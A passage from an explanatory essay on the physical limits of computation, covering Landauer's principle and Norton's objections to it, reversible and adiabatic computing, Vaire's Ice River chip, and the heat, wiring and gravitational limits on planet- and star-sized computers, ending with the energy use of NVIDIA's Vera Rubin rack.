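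Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, disputes the shorter derivation, which gives an unknown bit an entropy of k ln 2. While the partition is in place, the molecule is on one side, whether or not anyone knows which. The derivation gives this trapped molecule the same entropy as one that can move through the whole box. But removing the partition lets the molecule spread irreversibly, which must raise its entropy. Norton concludes that the derivation wrongly treats ignorance as a physical quantity.

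Norton still finds a minimum of k ln 2 by another route for what Norton calls strong erasure, a single procedure that works for both states and leaves the surroundings in the same condition either way. Weak erasure, which may leave a trace in the surroundings, has no minimum. Norton's example is to turn the box through ninety degrees, so that the molecule's up-or-down position holds the bit instead of its left-or-right position. Norton admits that this is hardly an interesting erasure, and knows of no procedure that leaves its trace only in a slight difference in heating. A computer that reuses its memory could not do this for long, because it would soon run out of places to put the old bits.

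Norton and the defenders agree that strong erasure of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. They disagree about bits that are more likely to have one value than the other. If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the usual formula gives a minimum of 0.33 kT on average, while Norton's gives 0.69 kT regardless of the odds.

Norton's other objection would make the limit irrelevant. At the scale of molecules, any process can run backwards by chance, and Norton argues that making it finish requires creating entropy. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of completion require 3k of entropy, over four times k ln 2, and odds of 10²⁸ to 1 require about 65k. Norton therefore holds that the slow steps in the standard proofs that create almost no entropy, including Szilard's expansion, are impossible.

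In 2007 James Ladyman and colleagues published a proof of Landauer's principle that used a cycle like Szilard's. *Landauer Defended* upheld the proof, and Norton (2013) replied in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended* that fluctuations ruin the steps it uses. Jordan and Manikandan's 2019 letter, *Some Like It Hot*, argued from the second law of thermodynamics that erasure must use energy, because a Szilard engine would break the law if erasure took none.

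The most careful reply is that of Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, which proves the principle from statistical mechanics without assuming that any process is reversible or ignoring fluctuations. Myrvold's proof concerns average heat, so individual runs can vary as widely as they like. It covers any procedure that follows a fixed schedule, exchanges heat only with ordinary baths and returns its equipment to its starting state. If such a procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, with entropy costs δ₁ to δₙ, then

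e^(−δ₁/k) + … + e^(−δₙ/k) ≤ 1.

For two states, the entropy released can equal k ln 2 for each. It can be small for one state only if it is large for the other.

Myrvold concedes that this would be an empty result if Norton were right about fluctuations, because the unavoidable waste would swamp it. To show otherwise, Myrvold replaces the piston with an electric field acting on a charged particle in the box. Slowly strengthening the field makes the probability that the particle is on the left as high as desired, and slowly weakening it returns the work, on average, even though the particle keeps jittering throughout. If that is right, a machine can use 65 kT for protection and recover most of it.

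Myrvold's analysis leaves out the equipment that generates the field. Norton's objection still has some force here, because that equipment is a physical system that must also complete each step. But one field can drive a great many boxes at once, so if the entropy needed to move the field reliably is a fixed amount per step, the entropy per bit can be very small.

Philosophers have not settled the link between erasure and entropy, and *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) still treats it as contested. But Norton's arguments give little reason to expect computation below the limit. Apart from weak erasure, which moves the bit elsewhere, they imply that erasure takes more energy, never less. For a computer that erases bits, kT ln 2 per bit is therefore a safe minimum, and the open question is how much more a real machine would need.

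Norton's claim about fluctuations matters more for computers that avoid erasure, because they too would have to dissipate energy if every molecular step must create several k of entropy. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that counts against the claim. Researchers moved charge slowly through a resistor without erasing any information, and the energy lost was far less than kT ln 2.

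## Can reversible computing avoid that cost?

A computer made entirely of slow steps that erase nothing could use far less energy than kT ln 2 per step, but useful operations such as AND do erase information. Landauer knew in 1961 that a circuit could make each AND reversible by keeping its inputs, but he thought this only postponed the erasure until the memory filled up. According to *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (Thomsen, 2012), Bennett found in 1973 that the computer could instead clear its memory by running its own steps backwards.

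### Compute, copy, run backwards

Suppose a microwave oven runs only if the door is shut, someone has pressed start and the timer is set. An ordinary circuit would use two AND gates. A reversible one can use the Toffoli gate, which flips a target bit if two control bits are both 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Applying the same gate twice restores the target, because two flips cancel. The circuit below has two scratch bits, A and B, and an output bit, all starting at 0. The values shown are for when all three inputs are 1.

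| Step | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip A if door and start are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip B if A and timer are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Flip the output if B is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steps 1 and 2 compute the answer, step 3 copies it, and steps 4 and 5 undo the computation. The scratch bits end at 0 whatever the inputs were, so the next calculation can use them. (A careful designer could write the answer straight into the output and save two steps, but the long form works for any program.)

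Resetting B in step 4 need not release heat, because the circuit still holds A and the timer bit, which together determine B. Frank (2020), in introductory workshop slides, stresses that an operation only has to be reversible for the states that actually occur. Setting a bit to 0 need not release heat if the bit is guaranteed to be 1 beforehand. If the bit is nearly always 1, the unavoidable entropy is nearly zero.

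Bennett's method leaves the input in memory alongside the answer. Thomsen notes that when the answer determines the input, another round of computing, copying and undoing can remove the input too. The oven's answer doesn't determine the inputs, since seven of the eight input combinations leave the oven off, so clearing the inputs for the next use discards information.

The fewest bits a machine can erase to get rid of a record is roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it, according to Vitányi's *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005). A few lines of code can produce a million digits of π, but a record of a million coin tosses can hardly be compressed. Finding the shortest program can take a number of steps that doubles with every extra bit in the record. A machine can stop the search early and use a fairly short program instead. For some records,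 there is a long series of increasing time limits, each of which lets the machine erase strictly fewer bits than the one before.

### The price in steps and memory

For a program of T steps, the simple method takes about 2T steps and has to store a history of the original T steps. At a billion steps a second and one byte per step, the history would fill a terabyte in 17 minutes.

Bennett later found a method that needs much less memory. He compares it to crossing a river on stepping stones, where a stone can be laid or lifted only if the one before it is in place. The machine divides the program into segments and saves a snapshot of its memory at the end of some of them. To cover a stretch of the program, it runs to the midpoint, saves a snapshot, runs to the end, and then repeats the first half to cancel the midpoint snapshot. Doubling the length of the program therefore triples the work,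 so a program of 2ᵐ segments takes 3ᵐ segments of running.

Each stretch can also be split into k parts instead of two, at n levels. According to Vitányi, simulating kⁿ segments this way takes (2k − 1)ⁿ segments of reversible running and n(k − 1) + 1 snapshots. Ignoring constant factors, the requirements for a program of 2²⁰ segments, or about a million, are as follows.

| Parts per stretch (k) | Levels (n) | Snapshots stored | Increase in steps |
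|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3,325 times |
| 4 | 10 | 31 | 269 times |
| 32 | 4 | 125 | 15 times |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,047 | 4 times |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 2 times |

If the original program takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the reversible version needs, again up to constant factors,

time T × (T/S)^ε and memory ε2^(1/ε) × S × (1 + log(T/S)),

where ε can be any positive number. A smaller ε brings the time closer to T, but the factor 2^(1/ε) makes the memory grow very quickly.

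Under the stepping-stone rule no method can do better, because n stones reach at most 2ⁿ − 1 places. A different technique needs only a constant factor more memory than the original program, but it takes exponential time. Frank and Ammer (2017) conjecture that Bennett's method achieves the smallest product of time and memory of any general method. They proved that reversible machines are at a disadvantage in an abstract setting where programs can consult a black box. This is evidence for the conjecture but doesn't settle it.

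Allowing a little erasure reduces the method's memory use and running time. By Vitányi's formula, a machine that may erase 1,023 snapshots can run the million-segment program with 12 snapshots in memory instead of 21, and in tens of times fewer steps. An ordinary computer would erase roughly a million snapshots' worth of bits on the same job, so this compromise still avoids about 99.9 per cent of the erasure.

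These are also the overheads for converting an arbitrary program. Only the irreversible steps need a record, and in many programs they are a small share of the total. Thomsen designed adders, a small processor and a version of a transform used in video compression that leave no unwanted bits, though this often meant rethinking the problem.

### Slow switching

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware can exploit it. In an ordinary chip, a wire represents a 1 by holding charge. Charging a wire of capacitance C from a supply at a fixed voltage V turns ½CV² into heat in the transistor, and draining the wire to ground turns another ½CV² into heat.

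Adiabatic switching instead raises the supply voltage gradually over a time τ. The charge CV then flows as a steady current of CV/τ, and if the transistor has resistance R, the loss is

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = CV² × RC/τ.

Doubling τ halves the loss, so the energy lost per operation is proportional to speed. This holds when τ is much longer than RC, the time the wire takes to charge by itself. Afterwards the supply voltage falls gradually and the charge flows back into the supply.

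The charge can return only if a transistor opens a path for it at the right moment, and controlling that transistor requires information about which wires are charged. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, points out that no such path exists unless the circuit un-computes the state. A circuit that has discarded its inputs can't do this, so it has to dump the charge.

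To use invented but plausible values, a circuit might have a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads and a supply of 0.7 volts. Charging it suddenly wastes 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 85,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Ramping the voltage up over one nanosecond, a hundred times RC, wastes 2 per cent of that. A ramp of 1.7 microseconds would waste only as much as the Landauer limit, and the formula has no minimum loss, so longer ramps would waste even less.

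Leakage stops the loss from falling indefinitely as the ramp slows, because the energy lost to leakage grows with time. For a ramp lasting τ, the total loss per operation has the form a/τ + bτ, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. If the wire in the example leaks 10 picoamperes, the best ramp lasts about 26 nanoseconds and the minimum loss is about 130 times the Landauer limit. This is about 660 times less than the loss from sudden charging, but reducing it further requires a transistor that leaks less or conducts better.

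### Frictionless billiard balls

A machine might avoid the energy-speed law by coasting. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of hard, perfectly elastic balls on a frictionless table. A ball on a given path represents a 1, and the absence of a ball represents a 0. Two balls that collide knock each other onto new paths, so a ball appears on one of those paths only if both were present, which computes AND. Because the collisions can also run backwards, they erase no information. Fredkin's student Andrew Ressler designed a fully programmable version that would run on only the balls' initial motion.

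*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) quotes Bennett's calculation that such a machine would fail even with perfect balls and a perfect table. Turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would change their gravitational pull enough to randomise the balls' motion "within a few hundred collisions". Heat and stray radiation would ruin it much sooner. Because the balls are round, one that arrives slightly off course leaves at a noticeably wrong angle, so errors grow with each collision. If the error only doubled each time, 300 collisions would multiply it by about 10⁹⁰.

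A machine could nudge each ball back onto its track, but then balls that had strayed by different amounts would end up in the same place. That is an irreversible operation, and the information about the errors has to leave as heat. Suppose that each bit goes wrong with probability p at every step. Restoring it discards at least

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The minimum erasure is 0.011 bits per step for an error rate of one in a thousand, and 0.00002 for one in a million. So correction brings erasure back, but the minimum depends on how often the hardware fails, not on how many ANDs the program contains. Real correction circuits would erase far more than this minimum, because they have to compute where each error is.

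Earley doubts that superconductors can avoid this cost, even though their currents flow without resistance. A system has to occupy a mixture of energy levels to change state at all, and the levels above the lowest one are again open to disturbance.

Earley's alternative is a machine moved by thermal motion, which could be a computer made of molecules. Each step happens forwards or backwards at random, and a slight energy gradient makes forwards a little more likely. If 50.5 per cent of the jumps go forwards, the machine gains one step for every hundred jumps and uses about 0.02 kT per step gained, roughly 3 per cent of the Landauer limit. Doubling the gradient doubles both the speed and the energy per step, so the energy per step is proportional to speed, as it is for slow switching.

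### Chips and simulations

The best measured result on a complete reversible system comes from Ice River, a test chip made by the London company Vaire Computing. In tests in August 2025, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who wrote the 2020 slides and now works for Vaire, describes Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers the energy.

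Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a second-hand summary of a trade-press report, gives more detailed figures. Compared with a conventional supply that switches abruptly, the chip used 1.77 times less energy to drive a plain bank of capacitors and 1.41 times less to drive an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. The adder result is a saving of 29 per cent, which agrees with Science News. The simulation had predicted a factor of 2. Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would concentrate on logic.

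In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept. The articles listed on Vaire's website run to September 2026 and include no results from a second chip. FirstPrinciples reports that the company hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. It also cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones, though nobody has measured a gain close to that.

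Simulations give larger savings than Ice River did. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) modelled a family of circuits that recover most of their charge without being fully reversible. At reduced frequencies, they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary logic. The best combination of speed and energy came at nearly 8 billion cycles a second, where the simplest gate's figures imply roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

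*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) calculates that a circuit with superconducting inductors could pass 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, a thirtyfold saving. If the whole circuit had to be kept at 4 kelvin, refrigeration would use 74 times as much energy as the circuit dissipated, which would outweigh that saving unless the circuit also needed less energy to begin with.

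### Would the saving survive in a whole machine?

Sceptics doubt that savings in a single gate carry over to a useful computer, because a circuit that generates perfect voltage ramps can waste as much energy as the logic saves. Designers therefore use a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth between the chip's capacitance and an inductor. It produces a smooth wave instead of an ideal ramp, and each swing loses a little energy. Ice River shows that a resonator on the chip can give a net energy saving, though so far a small one. In the 16-nanometre simulations, at 3 billion cycles a second, a realistic clock raised the simplest gate's energy use by no more than 2 per cent over an ideal wave, so the imperfect waveform seems to be a minor problem. That figure excludes the energy the clock generator itself uses.

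The extra circuitry may be harder to overcome. Reversible designs need additional wires, scratch bits and time to un-compute. This overhead can outweigh the recovered energy, so *RENESIS* compares the two for each circuit. *Zeptojoule Computing*, a set of slides from MIT, starts with a hundredfold advantage for superconducting devices but ends with only a fivefold reduction in energy for a grid of multiplying units. A factor as small as Ice River's 1.41 leaves almost no room for overhead. A general program converted by Bennett's method takes at least twice as many steps, which would more than cancel the saving.

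Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing is also slow. Cooler chips can sit closer together, which makes up for the slowness, but buying more chips costs more. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thought Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a hard job ahead.

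Frank responds that ordinary logic will stop becoming more efficient. In the 2020 slides, Frank estimates from the industry's own roadmap that thermal noise and the overheads of real circuits will keep it at around 1,000 electronvolts per bit, more than 50,000 times the Landauer limit. A reversible chip would only have to use less energy than that, and Frank knows of no fundamental limit on how efficient it could become. In other slides, for Sandia National Laboratories, Frank describes the remaining challenges as difficult but not insurmountable. Frank and Earley both have a stake in the answer, but the physics gives them a fairly strong case that large savings are possible. Their case is weaker on the amount of hardware needed to achieve those savings.

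On a fixed power supply, the extra steps in a reversible program also force each device to run more slowly. Suppose an agent needs a fixed number of answers per second, and its reversible program takes *a* times as many steps as the original. Each step can then use only 1/*a* of the energy, so each device must run *a* times more slowly. Since there are also *a* times as many steps, the number of devices rises as *a*². At the 15-fold overhead in the table above, the agent needs 225 times as many devices, plus memory for 125 snapshots. Answers per second per kilogram fall by at least a factor of 225, so an agent short of matter would want programs with very little overhead before it gave up erasing bits.

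## How large can a dense computer be?

A computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, gives the radius at which the two balance. If a ball of hardware releases p watts per cubic metre, and its surface has temperature T and radiates as well as any surface can, the radius is

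R = 3σT⁴ / p,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. A larger ball overheats.

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg uses a power density of 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a figure suggested by current processors. Even at 3,600 kelvin, where molecular matter melts, the ball's radius could be at most 29 centimetres. At 350 kelvin, which real chips tolerate, the limit is 26 micrometres. Real chips can be larger because air or liquid carries their heat to a much bigger surface.

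Cutting fins into the surface helps shed heat only up to a point. Earley explains that heat leaving a fold still has to cross the smallest convex surface around the machine, which is the shape a tightly stretched wrapping would take. A radiator can extend further out, but that surface then has to enclose the radiator too.

### How output grows with size

An irreversible computer releases at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total speed can grow no faster than its surface area A. A reversible computer can do better by running its devices more slowly, because each device then loses less energy per step.

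Suppose that N devices each take r steps per second and lose an energy of g × r per step, where g is a constant. Each device uses g × r² watts, so the total power P and the total speed C are

P = N × g × r² and C = N × r.

Eliminating r gives

C = √(P × N / g).

With a fixed power supply, total output is highest when all the devices run at the same speed. Each device's power use rises with the square of its speed, so moving work from a fast device to a slow one saves energy. Four times as many devices give twice the output for the same power, so extra matter is still useful when energy is scarce.

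In a large machine, P can grow only with the surface area A, while N can grow with the volume V. The output therefore grows with √(AV), so a ball's output grows with its radius to the power 2.5. Without noise, reversible devices could run at full speed without losing energy, and the output would grow with V. That would require a temperature of absolute zero, which no machine can reach. The table shows the effect of increasing a ball's radius from 1 metre to 10 metres.

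| Type of computer | Output grows with | Increase in output | Change in operations per second per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A | 100 times | falls to 10 per cent |
| Reversible, with noise | √(AV) | about 316 times | falls to 32 per cent |
| Reversible, without noise | V | 1,000 times | none |

Frank had already found the square-root law for one class of reversible machine, and Earley proved that no known kind of computer can beat it. For a quantum computer, the proof relies on frequent checks for errors. The chance that noise has caused an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the number of errors per second. But the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the rate of checks by the machine's energy, which grows only with its volume. Combining this limit with the limit on heat loss gives the square-root law. Earley gets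 the same law for slow, heavy moving parts and for molecules driven by thermal motion.

The size above which a reversible computer outperforms an irreversible one depends on how fast its devices are. Earley considers a ball 1 metre in radius that can radiate 500 watts per square metre. The ball is filled with molecular machines 10 nanometres across, each attempting one step per second, forwards or backwards. About 70 per cent of the attempts could go forwards, for a net 1.7 × 10²⁴ steps per second. An irreversible computer working at the Landauer limit could erase 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits per second with the same power, so the reversible one has no advantage.

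If each machine attempts a million steps per second instead, Earley's formula gives about 1.8 × 10²⁷ net steps, 800 times the irreversible figure. Faster devices would not help the irreversible computer, because at a million erasures per second each, a layer 17 devices deep would already produce all the heat the surface can radiate. The rest of the ball would have to be idle or serve as storage.

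### Faults and meetings

Two problems could bring the area law back. One is faults that arise inside the machine, for example from radioactive decay. Noise from outside enters through the surface, so it grows no faster than the machine's ability to get rid of it. Internal faults occur throughout the volume, and repairing them releases heat. Suppose each device in Earley's ball fails once a year and each repair releases only kT of heat. At a radius of about 11,000 kilometres, repairs alone would produce as much heat as the ball can shed. If each repair releases 1,000 kT, which seems more likely because the fault has to be found first, that radius falls to 11 kilometres.

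The other problem is communication, which Earley treats in the second paper of the series. Two machines must be at the same place at the same time to exchange data. But machines driven by thermal motion step backwards almost as often as forwards, so one that arrives early will probably move away before the other arrives. If b is the difference between the fraction of attempts that go forwards and the fraction that go backwards, a net step forwards takes about 1/b attempts, and a meeting takes at least about 1/b².

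In the ball with a million attempts per second, b is about 0.0004, so a machine gains one step every 2.4 milliseconds, but a meeting takes several seconds. The gap widens with size, because b² falls in proportion to A/V. The number of machines grows with V, so total meetings per second grow only with A. A reversible computer whose parts must meet at every step therefore loses its scaling advantage.

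Earley argues that this applies to other reversible computers as well, including quantum ones, unless the parts can predict exactly when they will meet. Giving extra energy to machines that are about to meet partly solves the problem. In the example, roughly one machine in 2,000 could have this extra energy at any moment without slowing the others much. Sharing memory causes a similar slowdown. According to the third paper, small machines that draw on a common pool (Earley's "resource distribution scheme") can use only a small part of it without extra energy, and supplying that energy slows them by a factor of about 1/b. So √(AV) is realistic only for work that divides into mostly independent pieces.

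### Hot and cold radiators

A hot surface gets rid of far more heat than a cold one, but each erased bit then costs more energy. A perfect radiator emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, and each erasure takes at least kT ln 2, so the greatest number of erasures per second per square metre is

σT⁴ / (kT ln 2) = σT³ / (k ln 2).

| Radiator temperature | Watts per square metre | Erasures per second per square metre | Erasures per joule |
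|---|---|---|---|
| 30 K | 0.046 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 300 K | 459 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 600 K | 7,350 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

Doubling the temperature allows eight times as many erasures per square metre of radiator but takes sixteen times the power. An agent with more energy per square metre of radiator would therefore run hotter.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) shows that the true ceiling is a third higher. Thermal radiation carries 4/3 as much entropy as the same heat would carry into an ordinary heat bath at the same temperature. An ideal machine could exploit this by emitting some of its heat at a lower effective temperature than its surface.

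Heat from the interior also has to reach the radiator, and the pipes that carry it take up space. Sandberg's post models a ball made of quantum dots, tiny specks of semiconductor that can hold single electrons, which releases about 62,000 watts per cubic metre at full speed. Each square metre of piping carries away 100,000 watts. In a ball with a radius of 1 kilometre, the formula leaves room for computing hardware in only about 0.5 per cent of the volume. (The post gives a lower figure, which does not match its formula.)

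Running the dots at 3 per cent of full speed cuts their heat output a thousandfold. Hardware can then fill 86 per cent of the ball, and the whole ball computes more than five times as much as before.

### Signal delay and wiring

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A computer with nanosecond cycles can therefore have a radius of at most 7.5 centimetres if a signal must cross it and return within one cycle. A one-way signal takes up to 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so the whole machine can synchronise only about 25 times a second.

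Sandberg's 1999 paper includes a design for a computer of this size, called Zeus. It is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing units, or nodes, are 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in one of their picosecond cycles. A signal takes 0.03 seconds, or 30 billion cycles, to travel from the centre to the surface.

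Nearly all of Zeus is wiring. Each node has 100 links to other nodes, of which 1 per cent are long-distance. Two nodes share each link, so there is half a long link per node. An average long link is 12,000 kilometres long and a tenth of a micrometre wide, so it takes up 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres. A node takes up 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres, so half a long link has about 2,200 times the volume of a node. Long links therefore fill about 99.95 per cent of Zeus, and the nodes would form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface. Long links would still fill 99.5 per cent of the volume if they made up 0.1 per cent of all links.

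These figures imply about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. Sandberg's paper gives 5 × 10³⁷, which would not fit in the ball, and its estimate of 10⁴⁹ operations per second is too high for the same reason. If each node performs one operation per cycle, the total is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second, roughly a ten-billionth of the ceiling Lloyd calculated for a single kilogram. The real total might be much higher, because each node could contain many smaller processors.

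Wiring also limits growth. When long links fill the ball, its volume grows as the radius cubed, but the volume of wiring per node grows in proportion to the radius. The number of nodes can therefore grow only as the radius squared, like the surface area, even if the computer releases no heat. Making the long links rarer or thinner as the machine grows could avoid this limit.

Zeus's computation would also have to be almost entirely reversible. At its planned temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate only 10¹⁰ watts into space, which would limit it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures per second. With one operation per node per cycle, it could erase at most one bit for every 200 million operations.

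Such delays hardly affect some work. An archive can take a second to find a file, and a search for a password or a drug molecule can be split into millions of separate searches that send a message only when they succeed. Many small simulations can also run independently. But a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result gains nothing from distant hardware, and a simulated storm needs constant exchange of data between neighbouring regions. A machine that must respond quickly to events around it also has to be small.

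The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg estimates that a similar software mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within about 30 metres. Larger systems can still work as hierarchies, in which small, fast groups do most of the work and slower layers coordinate them. Sandberg concludes that a planet-sized computer would probably be either reversible or mostly storage, and that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build.

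### Shells around a star

A star supplies much more power than a planet can radiate away, so a computer that uses all of that power has to spread out. A Dyson swarm is a large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Robert Bradbury popularised the idea of a matrioshka brain, a computer made of several such swarms nested like Russian dolls. The innermost swarm runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the swarm inside it.

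Whatever happens inside, the outermost layer has to radiate all the star's power. The Sun emits 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. If the outer layer radiates at 300 kelvin, its radius is

R = √(3.83 × 10²⁶ / (4πσ × 300⁴)) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres,

or about 1.7 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is a little beyond the orbit of Mars. Dividing the power by the Landauer limit gives a ceiling of about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Wright's more careful formula adds the factor of 4/3 and subtracts the entropy that sunlight already carries, which brings the ceiling to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.

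The nested layers add nothing to this. By Wright's formula, a layer at temperature T₁ around a star at temperature T₀ can erase bits at a rate proportional to

1/T₁ − 1/T₀.

A second layer at T₂, running on the first one's waste heat, adds computation proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. When this is combined with the first layer's 1/T₁ − 1/T₀, the T₁ terms cancel, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T₀, which is what the outer layer could have done alone. Wright finds that extra layers reduce the total if the engines that turn light into useful energy are less than ideal.

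Extra layers do help if the computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit, as today's do. If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature, the same energy can do useful work several times on its way out. Wright calculates that five layers, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, could together use 3.56 times the star's output. An unlimited number between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could use 5.4 times. The layer at 10 kelvin would need a radius of about 1,550 AU, so light from the star would take about nine days to reach it.

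A bigger, colder outer layer also raises the Landauer ceiling, but slowly. The layer's temperature falls as the square root of its radius and its mass grows as the radius squared, so the erasure rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent. In Sandberg's calculation, the best temperature for a single shell is 6 kelvin, twice that of the radiation that fills space, which implies a radius of about 4,500 AU. By Sandberg's formula, this shell could erase about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ bits per second (the paper prints a higher number). That is 26 times the simple ceiling for the 300-kelvin shell, but it would need 7 million times the area.

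Wright finds that an agent with too little matter to surround the star does best to place its collectors as close to the star as their materials can stand, because the stronger light there more than makes up for the higher temperature. Once there are enough collectors to block each other's light, moving them outwards works better. Wright puts the best total collecting area for a random swarm at a few times the area of a complete shell.

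Wright estimates that a shell 1 centimetre thick at 1 AU would need only about the mass of the Earth. By that estimate, the material in Zeus could make a shell about 6 millimetres thick at 1.7 AU. With both at 300 kelvin, the shell would support about 800 million times as many erasures per second as Zeus, because it has that much more area.

The drawback is that a signal would take 29 minutes to cross the shell. Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm at 1 AU with an average delay of 11 minutes between distant parts. It would run on 3 × 10²⁵ watts, about 8 per cent of the Sun's output, though Sandberg puts it at about 30 per cent. It could erase 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. Sandberg suggests using the swarm for processing and machines like Zeus outside it for cold storage.

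### Crushing and collapse

Gravity limits the size of a solid ball well before the ball is large enough to become a black hole. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density grows with the square of both its density and its radius. Sandberg estimates that diamond would give way at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals, a pressure reached at the centre of a diamond ball with a radius of 9,760 kilometres. Zeus is only just below this limit. Halving the density doubles the largest possible radius and quadruples the mass, but signals then take twice as long to cross.

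Sandberg lists several ways around the limit. A stream of magnetic pellets fired upwards and deflected back down could hold up the outer layers. Electric charge on every part could cancel the gravitational attraction between them, although the charged ball would attract stray particles of opposite charge. Both methods need constant upkeep. A swarm avoids the problem because each piece stays up by orbiting.

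Earley's limit applies to much larger objects. Every mass has a Schwarzschild radius, the size at which it becomes a black hole if it does not spin. This radius grows in proportion to the mass, while the mass of a ball of fixed density grows with its volume, so a large enough ball always collapses. At the density of water, the two radii are equal at about 4 × 10¹¹ metres, or 2.7 AU, and a mass of about 140 million Suns. The ball collapses slightly before it reaches this size, when its radius is 9/8 of its Schwarzschild radius, because the pressure at its centre becomes infinite.

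Denser matter reaches the limit at a smaller size. Sandberg's third design, Chronos, packs 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms of quark matter, a state of matter that may exist inside neutron stars, into a ball about 100 kilometres in radius. The Schwarzschild radius of that mass is about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rapid spin to keep Chronos from collapsing. But by the paper's formula for a spinning black hole, the angular momentum needed is about 3,700 times what the ball would have if all its mass circled the equator at the speed of light. Chronos would therefore be a black hole.

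An agent with enough matter to reach the limit could build a larger computer by leaving the middle empty. A hollow shell has a lower average density than a solid ball of the same material, so it can be wider without collapsing. Its mass can then grow only in proportion to its radius, so the output of a reversible computer grows as the radius to the power 1.5 instead of 2.5. At still larger sizes, the computer reaches the Margolus–Levitin limit, and its output grows only in proportion to its radius.

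Hollowing out the computer also makes it run faster as seen from far away. Gravity slows clocks, most of all at the centre of a solid ball. Earley calculates that a solid ball on the point of collapse would appear from a distance to run at 17 per cent of its normal speed. Every part of a thin shell with the same mass and radius would run at 33 per cent, so the shell would deliver almost twice as much computing to outsiders. Software minds inside either computer would notice no slowdown, because their thoughts would slow with the clocks.

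## How far from the limits are today's chips and the brain?

Zeus and Uranos are theoretical designs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, one of the newest computers on sale, is a cabinet with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. It is sold for training and running AI models.

Its peak speed is 2.52 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, using very rough numbers of four bits each. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. NVIDIA also advertises 3.6 × 10¹⁸, but only for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip. The server maker Supermicro, in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. If a rack draws that much power at peak speed, the energy per operation is as follows.

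| Size of number | Operations per second | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 31 million |
| 8 bits | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 63 million |
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 270 million |
| 64 bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 33 billion |

### A floating-point operation is not one erasure

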